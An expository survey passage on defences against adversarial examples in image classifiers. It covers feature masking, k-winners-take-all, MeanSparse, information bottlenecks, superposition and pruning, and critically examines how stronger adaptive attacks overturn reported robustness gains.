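The theory that a single unnecessary feature makes a classifier vulnerable led three of its proponents to a defence inside the network. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, rank the features that enter the last layer and set the most sensitive ones to zero:

1. For each training image x, make an adversarial copy x′.
2. Compute the features of both, g(x) and g(x′).
3. Add the size of each feature's change, |g(x) − g(x′)|, to a running total.
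4. Permanently mask the features with the highest totals, without retraining the network.

DeepCloak selects features using only information from the attack. The invented example below has four features and two images. The last two columns, which DeepCloak does not use, show each feature's weight in the correct class's score and the most that changes in that feature could have altered the score.

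| Feature | Change, image 1 | Change, image 2 | Total | Weight | Total × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.00 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

If DeepCloak masks only one feature, it masks B, because B changes most. But the attack affects the output mainly through C, which has twenty times B's weight. Ranking features by change multiplied by weight would select C instead, although masking C might reduce clean accuracy more.

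Gao and colleagues tested four networks with a one-step attack at a budget of 10, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after masking.

| Network | Features masked | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 1% of 256 | 29.61 | 39.23 | 94.30 | 93.72 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 2% of 256 | 29.61 | 42.34 | 94.30 | 91.32 |
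| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10% of 512 | 23.60 | 26.32 | 93.63 | 93.40 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 9% of 640 | 25.46 | 29.93 | 95.37 | 94.70 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10% of 200 | 55.86 | 58.39 | 98.27 | 98.07 |

In these networks, the amount of redundancy removed poorly predicts the gain in accuracy under attack. Removing about 51 features from VGG had almost no effect on clean accuracy, so those features were nearly redundant for the task, but accuracy under attack rose by less than three points. Removing about five features from ResNet-164 raised accuracy under attack by almost 13 points but lowered clean accuracy by three, which suggests that some of the five were useful. Masking more of its features brought no further gain.

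The improvement may disappear under a better attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no robust accuracy under iterative attacks with slightly smaller perturbations, so the one-step attack missed many adversarial examples even before any masking. Gao and colleagues describe making adversarial copies of the test images and running them on each network. If they made these copies only once, for the unmasked network, the attack did not take the mask into account. An attacker who knew the mask could compute gradients through the masked network, since multiplying a feature by 0 or 1 does not hide the gradients of the remaining features.

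### Masks that change with the input

DeepCloak uses the same mask for every image. Gao and colleagues also tried a separate mask for each class, which did slightly worse when they masked few features. Two later methods, channel-wise activation suppressing (Bai and colleagues, 2021) and the related CIFS (Yan and colleagues, 2021), build class-specific importance into training. Both were motivated by the observation that attacks greatly change the distribution of activations inside a network. They estimate how important each channel is for predicting a class, without directly comparing clean and attacked features, then adjust the activations to reduce the influence of less important channels.

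Such a mask depends on the input's class, which is unknown at test time, so the defence has to use its own prediction. An attacker who changes that prediction may also make the defence suppress the wrong channels. An adaptive attack therefore has to target the class prediction used to choose the mask as well as the final prediction.

*Less is More* (Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues, 2021) quotes 51.23% robust accuracy and 83.86% clean accuracy for CIFS on CIFAR-10. Its own adversarially trained network had 47.33% and 84.68%. The gain of about four points in robust accuracy is modest, and differences in training could account for some of it because the figures come from different papers. RobustBench lists neither channel suppression nor CIFS among its 99 CIFAR-10 entries for L∞ attacks.

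Ozfatura and colleagues instead select, for each image, the features that stay consistent when the image changes slightly. They began with an idealised experiment in which an "oracle" with access to both the clean image and its attacked version masked the 50 features before the last layer that differed most between the two. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

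| Oracle mask in training | Oracle mask in testing | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47.33 | 84.68 |
| Yes | Yes | 81.63 | 83.18 |
| Yes | No | 44.66 | 80.31 |
| No | Yes | 39.30 | 84.54 |

They conclude that a classifier restricted to the right features could be almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. But the mask may also contain information about the true label. PGD uses that label to choose the perturbation, so which 50 features change most may depend on it, and a network trained with these masks could learn to recognise the pattern of zeros. This would explain why the mask helped only the network that had trained with it. Alternatively, the masks may have made adversarial training easier, so the network could keep more useful features. Training a classifier on the masks alone would show how much they reveal about the label.

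A real defender has no clean image for comparison. Ozfatura and colleagues therefore generate a reference image by running a kind of attack in reverse. Starting from the image received, they take ten steps that reduce the total size of its features:

x̂(t+1) = Proj[ x̂(t) − α · sign(∇‖z(x̂(t))‖₁) ].

Here z gives the features before the last layer, and Proj keeps the image within 8/255 of the one received. One version of the defence masks the 50 features that differ most between the received image and the reference image. The other classifies the reference image directly. The defence uses known pairs of clean and attacked images in training, but not in the comparison at test time.

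On CIFAR-10, the masking version had 63.40% robust accuracy and 82.15% clean accuracy, compared with 54.63% and 82.00% for the other version. On CIFAR-100, masking raised robust accuracy from 23.87% to 28.59% at the end of training. The gain was only 2.35 points when each network's best checkpoint was used, partly because the network with ordinary adversarial training had got worse late in training.

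The 63.40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high, since the best network of similar size on RobustBench has 58.50%, even with 100 million additional synthetic training images. Increasing PGD from 20 to 40 steps reduced the masking version's accuracy only to 62.87%, but more steps do not help if the attack has the wrong gradients. The defence takes the sign of a gradient ten times and then selects the top 50 changes, and both operations have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. An adaptive attack would need a workable substitute for these gradients, like the one Athalye and colleagues used for rounding. Until someone runs such an attack, the result is weak evidence of robustness.

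### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's k-winners-take-all (2020) also selects different features for each input, but it needs no reference image and uses no attack information to make the selection. In each layer it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

φ(a)_i = a_i if a_i is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose k is 1 and the activations are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. The output is (5.0, 0, 0). If an attacker raises the second activation by 0.2, the output becomes (0, 5.1, 0), so a small change has replaced one strong feature with another. The gradient before the change does not reflect this possibility, because it is zero with respect to the second activation.

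The output of a k-winners-take-all network jumps as the input changes, which causes gradient masking. A RobustBench entry that uses this method has a clean accuracy of 79.28%. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% under an attack that combined PGD with 30 restarts of Square Attack. An adaptive attack reduced the robust accuracy of another k-winners-take-all network to 0.16%, even though that network had also undergone adversarial training. Adversarial training alone normally does much better, so the jumps appear to have undone most of its benefit.

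### MeanSparse

Feature suppression can also be added to a network that is already robust. MeanSparse (2024) does this after adversarial training, by removing small deviations of a feature from its mean. Let μ be the mean of a feature over the training data, σ its standard deviation and α a constant that sets the strength of the defence. An activation a becomes

μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and stays at a otherwise.

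The method does not compute the means and standard deviations by comparing clean and attacked inputs. It assumes that small deviations contribute little to clean accuracy but that an attacker can exploit them.

For example, suppose μ is 0.50 and ασ is 0.10. An attack that moves the activation from 0.55 to 0.58 has no effect because both values become 0.50. An attack that moves it from 0.58 to 0.61 crosses the edge of the band, and the output jumps from 0.50 to 0.61. The operator enlarges a change of 0.03 to 0.11, much as rounding does to pixels near a threshold. Inside the band the gradient is zero, so the exact gradient gives an attacker no information about which activations are about to cross the edge.

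RobustBench has since tested MeanSparse with an adaptive attack that runs the operator normally but replaces its gradient with a smoother substitute. The attack uses both versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The table compares three adversarially trained networks, one of them from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, with and without MeanSparse. All figures are percentages at an L∞ budget of 8/255. For the original networks, robust accuracy is the lowest known figure.

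| Network | Clean, original | Clean, MeanSparse | Robust, original | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.68 | 93.60 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.27 | 93.24 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 75.13 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.0 to 2.1 points of robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Under the adaptive attack, all three networks did 0.4 to 2.1 points worse with MeanSparse than without it. The comparison is reasonably fair to MeanSparse, since the original networks have no such operator to hide their gradients. The small deviations that MeanSparse removes may have contained information the robust networks were using, or the jumps at the edge of the band may have helped the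 attacker.

As of April 2026, MeanSparse still held second and seventh place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and second place on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard. These positions mostly reflect the strength of the networks MeanSparse was applied to, since each network ranks higher without it.

### Removing redundant features from the training data

A designer can also remove features from only the training images, leaving the network and its test inputs unchanged. In *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) removed fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training images. They described each image as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG does for small blocks, and kept only the coarsest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 patterns in each colour. This removes three quarters of the patterns, but the objects remain easy to recognise.

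They were mainly interested in distribution shift, where test data differ systematically from training data without anyone attacking the classifier. Networks trained on the original images did badly on the filtered ones, while networks trained on filtered images did equally well on both. Training on the original images had made networks rely on fine detail, so they failed when it was missing. The networks trained on filtered images did not depend on that detail because it was absent from their training data.

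To find out which features a network uses, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how far they had to move an image within a given range of frequencies before the network's classification changed. They used a version of the DeepFool attack to help identify the features, but filtered the images with a simple frequency cut-off. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the distances were similar at all frequencies. After training on filtered images, the network tolerated much larger changes at high frequencies. Fine-tuning an ordinary network on filtered images for a few epochs had the same effect.

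The fine detail was relevant in the sense used here, because it helped to predict the label, but much of it duplicated information in the coarse patterns. Removing it lowered DenseNet-121's test accuracy from 93.0% to 89.67% when the network was trained only on filtered images, and to 90.79% after fine-tuning.

The architecture is again probably why this result seems to conflict with the theory of Melamed and colleagues, which concerns fully connected networks with two layers. In those networks, training leaves random weights on directions that the data do not use. The filtered images contain no high frequencies, so a network trained on them might be expected to remain sensitive there. But a convolutional network applies the same filters to every small patch of an image, and the patches of a smoothed photograph still vary in many ways. Training can therefore change weights that also affect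 the network's response to fine detail.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the difference between the original and filtered images as very small, with an average L2 distance of 0.025 on the test set, far below an attack budget of 1. That figure seems implausibly small for the L2 distance over a whole image. Spread over 3,072 values, it would mean a typical change of 0.00045 per value, about a ninth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. If 0.025 is instead the typical change per value, the L2 distance is about 1.4, and the filtered images are not especially close to the originals.

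They suggest that adding high-frequency noise during training could probably produce the same tolerance, but would take many more training epochs. Filtering is simpler, and because it adds nothing to the network at test time, it does not hide gradients from an attacker. But it improves tolerance only at the frequencies it removes. On ImageNet, ordinary networks already tolerated large changes at high frequencies and were most sensitive at low ones. An attacker can still exploit those low frequencies, because filtering them out would remove the objects themselves.

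## Narrowing the internal representation

Filtering or masking features requires a rule for choosing which ones to remove, such as low variance or a large response to an attack. Another approach limits how much information about the input can pass through one layer and lets training determine what to keep. If the limit is tight enough, the network has to discard information that isn't needed to predict the label, which should leave a representation close to a minimal sufficient statistic.

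### The information bottleneck

Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the representation in the chosen layer. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, looks for the Z that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X).

The first term increases with the information the representation keeps about the label, and the second subtracts β for every bit it keeps about the input. Suppose an image shows either a cat or a dog with equal probability, so the label carries one bit. A representation that records the label and three bits about the background scores 1 − 4β. One that records only the label scores 1 − β, which is higher for any positive β. If β is above 1, a representation that records nothing scores highest, at 0, so a bottleneck this strong leaves the classifier unable to tell cats from dogs.

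Mutual information is hard to compute for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with bounds that ordinary training can optimise. Their method, known as VIB, works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of K numbers.
2. The network draws each of the K numbers at random from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Together they form z.
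3. A second network predicts the label from z.
4. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus β times a penalty, which for each number is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty measures how far the distribution is from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is zero when the two are the same, and z is then noise that carries no information about the image. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. Shrinking σ to 0.1 with the mean at 0 raises it to 1.8 nats. The average total penalty is an upper limit on I(Z; X).

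Alemi and colleagues expected the noise to make it harder for small perturbations to pass through the layer. If an attack moves μ from 2.0 to 2.1 while σ is 1, the second network receives nearly the same distribution as before.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed a variant, CEB, that targets only the information left over once the label is known:

I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z).

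For the representation with three bits about the background, this quantity is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. It is zero when Z contains only information about the label. It equals the redundancy R in *One Bit Matters* if the input determines the label and Z is both a sufficient statistic and a fixed function of the input.

CEB is simple to implement, as Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, show. During training, the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the encoder's output f(x). It also learns a centre μ_y for each class, and training adds a penalty that averages

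(e^(−ρ) / 2) · ‖f(x) − μ_y‖².

A lower ρ gives a stronger bottleneck. Basic VIB pulls the representation of every image towards the same centre, while CEB pulls it towards the centre of the image's own class.

### The robustness first claimed

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues found that ordinary networks had 0% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, while VIB networks did much better over a broad range of β. But the VIB networks were also surprisingly robust when β was close to zero and the penalty hardly limited information, so compression cannot account for all of the improvement. They attribute this robustness to the architecture, which behaves approximately like a quadratic classifier.

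For ImageNet, they trained a bottleneck on features that an existing network had computed. Their best version passed about 45 bits per image, compared with more than 10,000 when β was zero. Its accuracy on clean images was 80.12%, versus 78.75% for the same design without a bottleneck. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes only about 10 bits, so most of the 45 may still have been unnecessary.

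They then tried to make the network classify 30 images as "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded against the ordinary networks but reached its target on only 17 of the 30 images with VIB. The perturbations also had to be larger, averaging 43.27 in L2 length, compared with 6.45 without the bottleneck. The VIB network still misclassified the other 13 images, but not as soccer balls.

The claims for CEB were stronger. In Fischer's tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, robustness increased as ρ fell, and CEB did better than VIB at every setting. Under seven steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, a CEB network with 97.51% clean accuracy beat Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at almost every budget. Fischer and Alemi reported similar results with 20 steps. Their CEB networks and an ordinary baseline had between 93.9% and 95.1% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the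 adversarially trained network. Many of the CEB networks also withstood L∞ attacks better than the adversarially trained network, even though only that network had trained against them.

If these results had held up, a small change to the loss would have beaten adversarial training without reducing clean accuracy the way adversarial training does. But the result depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% robust accuracy, and the theory of compression gives no reason why batch normalisation should matter. Under the L2 attack, an undefended network also kept 66% accuracy, while the adversarially trained one kept only 45.7%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to another norm, but a weak attack could also explain why the undefended network did so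 well.

Fischer argued that the networks were not masking their gradients, because adversarial examples made on two other networks did less damage than direct attacks. This rules out one sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, but the direct attack may still have been weak, since adversarial examples often transfer poorly between networks.

### The re-evaluation

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods with stronger attacks. Co-author Alexander Alemi had also worked on the original VIB paper and *CEB Improves Model Robustness*.

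On MNIST, VIB networks had more than 10% accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. When Korshunova and colleagues then used PGD with a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy fell to zero after enough restarts from new random points. At a budget of 0.1, the VIB networks could be less robust than an ordinary network when the attack was restarted.

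On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks had higher accuracy under 20 steps of PGD than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training, so the attack was clearly missing adversarial examples. A stronger attack, combining AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with one that targets different wrong classes in turn, reduced every undefended network to 0% accuracy. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely between training runs, and the best had 15.8%.

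Korshunova and colleagues concluded that gradient masking had probably influenced the earlier results and that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence. They left open whether bottlenecks give any protection. Some CEB networks were significantly better than the undefended ones, but they could not explain the variation between runs. The loss was also unusually flat around the test images, so a better attack might reduce the 15.8% further.

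### Why low information does not ensure robustness

The bottleneck penalty is an average over the training images, so it does not constrain the encoder's output on other inputs. Suppose each input is a single number, with every cat at 0.2 and every dog at 0.8. An encoder outputs −3 for inputs below 0.21 and +3 for inputs above it, and the class centres are also −3 and +3. The CEB penalty on f(x) is zero, and the classifier makes almost no mistakes, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 rarely carries z from −3 past 0. But an attacker who moves a cat from 0.2 to 0.22 changes the encoder's output from −3 to +3, which is six times the noise's standard deviation, so the classifier almost always labels the cat a dog.

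An encoder with its threshold at 0.5 would tolerate a change of almost 0.3, but it has the same loss on the training data, so training does not favour it. The noise protects against small changes in z, but the attacker makes small changes in x, and the objective does not limit how much the encoder can amplify them. Korshunova and colleagues similarly note that these losses do not penalise mistakes on perturbed inputs, so the decision boundary can lie anywhere between the training images. The encoder in the example is also flat on both sides of its threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Something similar may explain the flat loss they found around real images.

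Another limitation of mutual information is that it gives a bit from an easily reversed feature the same weight as a bit from a stable one. Fischer had suggested that compression would scale down non-robust features, so an attacker would have to change them much more. Korshunova and colleagues tested this idea with two features. The first lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign, a single bit, always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign is right 90% of the time. Their VIB classifier still relied partly on the second feature, so an attacker could fool it by shifting that feature by 1. They could not determine whether the training algorithm, the approximate objective or something else was responsible.

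Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, agree that the noise-based methods resist attacks poorly, but blame the noise itself. In their method, one network estimates I(X; Z) while the encoder is trained to lower that estimate, which removes the need for random noise. "Adversarial" in the name refers to this contest between the two networks. They report better robustness than several other bottleneck methods against attacks including one-step attacks and DeepFool. However, their penalty is still an average over the data, so an encoder with a badly placed threshold would satisfy it too.

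### Bottlenecks built for communication and privacy

A camera can save bandwidth by sending a remote classifier only the information the classifier needs. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) compares two places to put the bottleneck that limits what is sent. A shallow bottleneck replaces roughly the first 1% of the network and is small enough to run on the camera, while a deep one comes just before the last layer. The table shows the paper's results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with bits per image calculated from its per-pixel figures.

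| Bottleneck | Bits per image | Accuracy lost, one-step attack | Accuracy lost, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.6 | 88.9 |
| Shallow | about 580 | 42.9 | 7.2 |
| Deep | about 32 | 34.1 | 6.5 |

The paper gives the losses in percentage points, but the loss of 88.9 is larger than the average clean accuracy it reports for CIFAR-10, 85.25%. Some of the losses may therefore be percentages of clean accuracy.

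Furutanpey and colleagues conclude that both bottlenecks help and that deeper ones help more. However, the small losses under the Carlini–Wagner attack call for caution, because that attack can enlarge its perturbation when necessary and so normally succeeds on almost every image. A loss of about 7 points suggests that it often failed to find adversarial examples, which gradient masking would also cause. The one-step attack did much more damage, though with larger perturbations.

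They also found that the compressor gives attackers another target. Many systems of this kind use a generative network to encode and rebuild the image. An attack on that network can make it rebuild a completely different image, which is then passed to the classifier.

Privacy researchers have tried to make networks depend less on the details of their inputs to prevent model inversion attacks. In such an attack, someone uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested three of these defences with AutoAttack. MID penalises mutual information between images and internal features. BiDO penalises another measure of dependence, called HSIC. TL-DMI uses the private images to train only some of the network's parameters. The table gives accuracy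 in per cent for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Defence | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 89.9 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| MID | 95.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| BiDO | 92.8 | 84.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All three defences had 0% robust accuracy at about 8/255, but so did the undefended network, so the results at that budget don't show whether the defences helped or hurt. At smaller budgets, the defended networks were usually less robust than the undefended one. MID was a partial exception on CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs. At ε = 0.0025, ResNet-152 had 13.9% robust accuracy with MID and 5.0% without a defence, but at ε = 0.0005 it had 54.2% with MID and 67.5% without.

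Torp and colleagues argue that these defences protect privacy by shifting the network towards non-robust features, which look meaningless to a person when reconstructed. Their experiment provides less evidence about networks that actually carry less information, because only MID noticeably reduced HSIC in the deepest layer where they measured it. HSIC there was 72.7 without a defence, 62.0 with MID, 73.6 with BiDO and 72.6 with TL-DMI.

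### When features outnumber dimensions

A narrow layer may also create vulnerability of its own. Many researchers think of a network's features as directions in the space of its activations. If a layer has n dimensions, it can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that has to let their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If the features have strengths a_i and directions v_i of length 1, the layer contains h = Σ a_i v_i. Reading feature j back from the layer gives

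v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all i other than j.

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural inputs if few features are present at once, but an attacker can combine features in ways that don't occur in natural inputs.

Take three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Each feature stands for a class, and the true class is the one whose feature is strongest. The network's scores are:

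- score 1 = a₁ + 0.71a₃
- score 2 = a₂ + 0.71a₃
- score 3 = a₃ + 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂

| Feature strengths | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | True class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 3 |

The attacker raised only feature 2, but the network now outputs class 3, although feature 3 is absent. With a third dimension, all the directions could be at right angles to each other. Each score would then equal the strength of its own feature, and the output would change only when the true class changed.

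*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) derives the best L2 attack on a linear network of this kind. To raise the score of class t over that of class s, the attacker changes each feature i in proportion to v_i · (v_t − v_s). In the example, an attack from class 1 to class 3 changes the three features in the ratio −0.29 to 0.71 to 0.29. The largest change is to feature 2, which belongs to neither class.

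The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. An attacker trying to change the prediction from class 1 to class 2 can't use feature 3, because it adds equally to both scores. If its direction were (0.71, −0.71) instead, it would add to score 1 and subtract from score 2, so the attacker would lower the feature.

This theory is compatible with the information bottleneck, since a layer can carry few bits and still have many dimensions. A ten-dimensional layer can give each of ten classes its own direction and carry no other information. But limiting information by making the layer smaller may force directions to overlap. Fischer's Fashion-MNIST networks, for example, used a four-dimensional representation for ten classes.

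### Testing the effect of overlap

Stevinson and colleagues first used a synthetic task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers and computes a score for each of k classes. Because the true class follows from a simple sum, they could check whether an attack had changed it. When m equalled k, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any perturbation budget they tried. When m was smaller than k, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the theoretical ones (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97).

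The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.2.

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy falls steadily as more classes share each dimension. Each step along a row also adds classes, which could make the task harder for other reasons, but comparing the two rows largely removes that problem. A network with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1% robust accuracy, while one with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2%. The lack of dimensions therefore seems to cause the vulnerability in this task. With one class per dimension, robust accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded, perhaps because the figures include inputs that the network misclassifies without an attack or whose true class changed.

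The same mechanism may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged the directions in almost the same way when the synthetic data strongly constrained the arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, the arrangements varied and only 5% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and combine information from all of them. They placed a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions before the last layer. For each successful attack on a CIFAR-10 image, they used the last layer's weights to predict how much the perturbation would raise or lower the score of every class other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changes the predicted class from "truck" to "car" might also raise the score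 for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". They compared the predicted pattern of changes with the actual pattern, which they estimated from the gradients of the scores.

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy (%) | Correlation between predicted and actual pattern | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7 | 0.89 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 0.81 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.4 | 0.59 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 0.16 | 13.8 |

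The correlation includes only successful attacks, so it measures their form, not how often attacks succeed. It could be 0.89 even for a network that almost no attack could fool. The last column measures how often attacks succeed, using a separate test with slightly different clean accuracies. Going from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points, even though clean accuracy rose by about 30 points.

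Stevinson and colleagues take the flat last column as evidence that the networks' vulnerability does not come simply from a lack of capacity. But the column also shows that giving every class its own dimension in the last layer was not enough to protect these networks. Attackers may have exploited overlap in earlier layers, or something unrelated to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

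The pattern does not depend on the low clean accuracy of the narrowest transformer. In ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.80 with two dimensions to 0.33 with ten, although clean accuracy was high at both widths (94.5% and 97.2%). The pattern also appeared in transformers without a built-in bottleneck. When a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the representation's effective dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Melamed and colleagues proved that such a penalty can make a network less vulnerable along directions the data do not use. The penalty may therefore reduce one weakness while increasing another.

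Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a bolder claim, that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They support it with three experiments:

- **Changing superposition in small networks.** The networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. When fewer features were present at a time, the networks packed in more features per dimension. An attack of a given relative size then generally increased the reconstruction error more.
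- **Changing robustness in small networks.** Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The average interference between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.
- **Changing robustness in ResNet-18.** They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately.

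In the small networks, vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, even though superposition was increasing. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. This agrees with the example of the two arrangements, where the same number of features in the same number of dimensions led to different attacks. The small networks also reconstruct features instead of classifying inputs, so a larger error is not quite the same as an adversarial example.

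The ResNet-18 result is more indirect, because no one can yet count all the features in a real network. Gorton and Lewis treat the autoencoder's error as a proxy for superposition and say they have no other explanation for why it fell. But adversarial training may confine the activations to fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

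Stevinson and colleagues used bottlenecks to change superposition directly in the last layer of a vision transformer and see whether robustness changed, which an earlier group had no way to do in a real network. As the bottleneck widened, the average overlap between the classes' directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack hardly changed.

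## Pruning weights and channels

A bottleneck narrows one layer of a network, whereas pruning can remove parts from every layer. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, and structured pruning removes whole channels together with the filters that produce them. Removing channels speeds up a network on any computer, while removing individual weights leaves matrices with scattered zeros, which run much faster only on special hardware. However, a network can usually lose a much larger share of its individual weights than of its channels before accuracy suffers.

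A mask m records which weights stay. It has a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove, so the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) turns the weights (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02) into (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). Ordinary pruning looks for the mask with at most K ones that minimises the loss on clean training images:

Σ L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where θ is the list of weights and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. No one can try every mask, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 weights out of 100. The usual shortcut is to remove the weights closest to zero and then fine-tune the network, which means training the remaining weights a little longer.

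### Sparse networks without adversarial training

Guo and colleagues claimed in a 2018 paper on sparse networks that moderate pruning makes deep networks more robust. They based this partly on a theorem that assumes each weight is removed at random with some probability and the others keep their values. Under these assumptions, removing more weights lowers, on average, an upper limit on how fast the class scores can change near an input. Real pruning instead removes the smallest weights, which contribute little to that rate of change, and the fine-tuning afterwards can enlarge the others.

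Their experiments are more relevant. They repeatedly pruned and retrained two small networks for MNIST and two deeper ones for CIFAR-10, none with adversarial training. Accuracy under one-step L∞ attacks rose with sparsity, as did the average L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example that DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack found. Both measures fell once the networks had lost too many weights.

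Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks from an earlier pruning paper by two of the same authors:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy, one-step attack | Average distance, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

DeepFool needed smaller perturbations to fool both pruned networks. In the main experiments, too, robustness sometimes dropped sharply before clean accuracy did. A designer who prunes until clean accuracy starts to fall, much as *One Bit Matters* recommends for JPEG, could therefore prune too much without noticing.

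The evidence that moderate sparsity improves robustness is also weaker than it looks. Neither L∞ attack was iterative, so the gains might disappear under PGD. Guo and colleagues mention that their CIFAR-10 ResNets could resist some DeepFool examples, and that the attack's later steps then made little sense. The attack may have been following misleading gradients.

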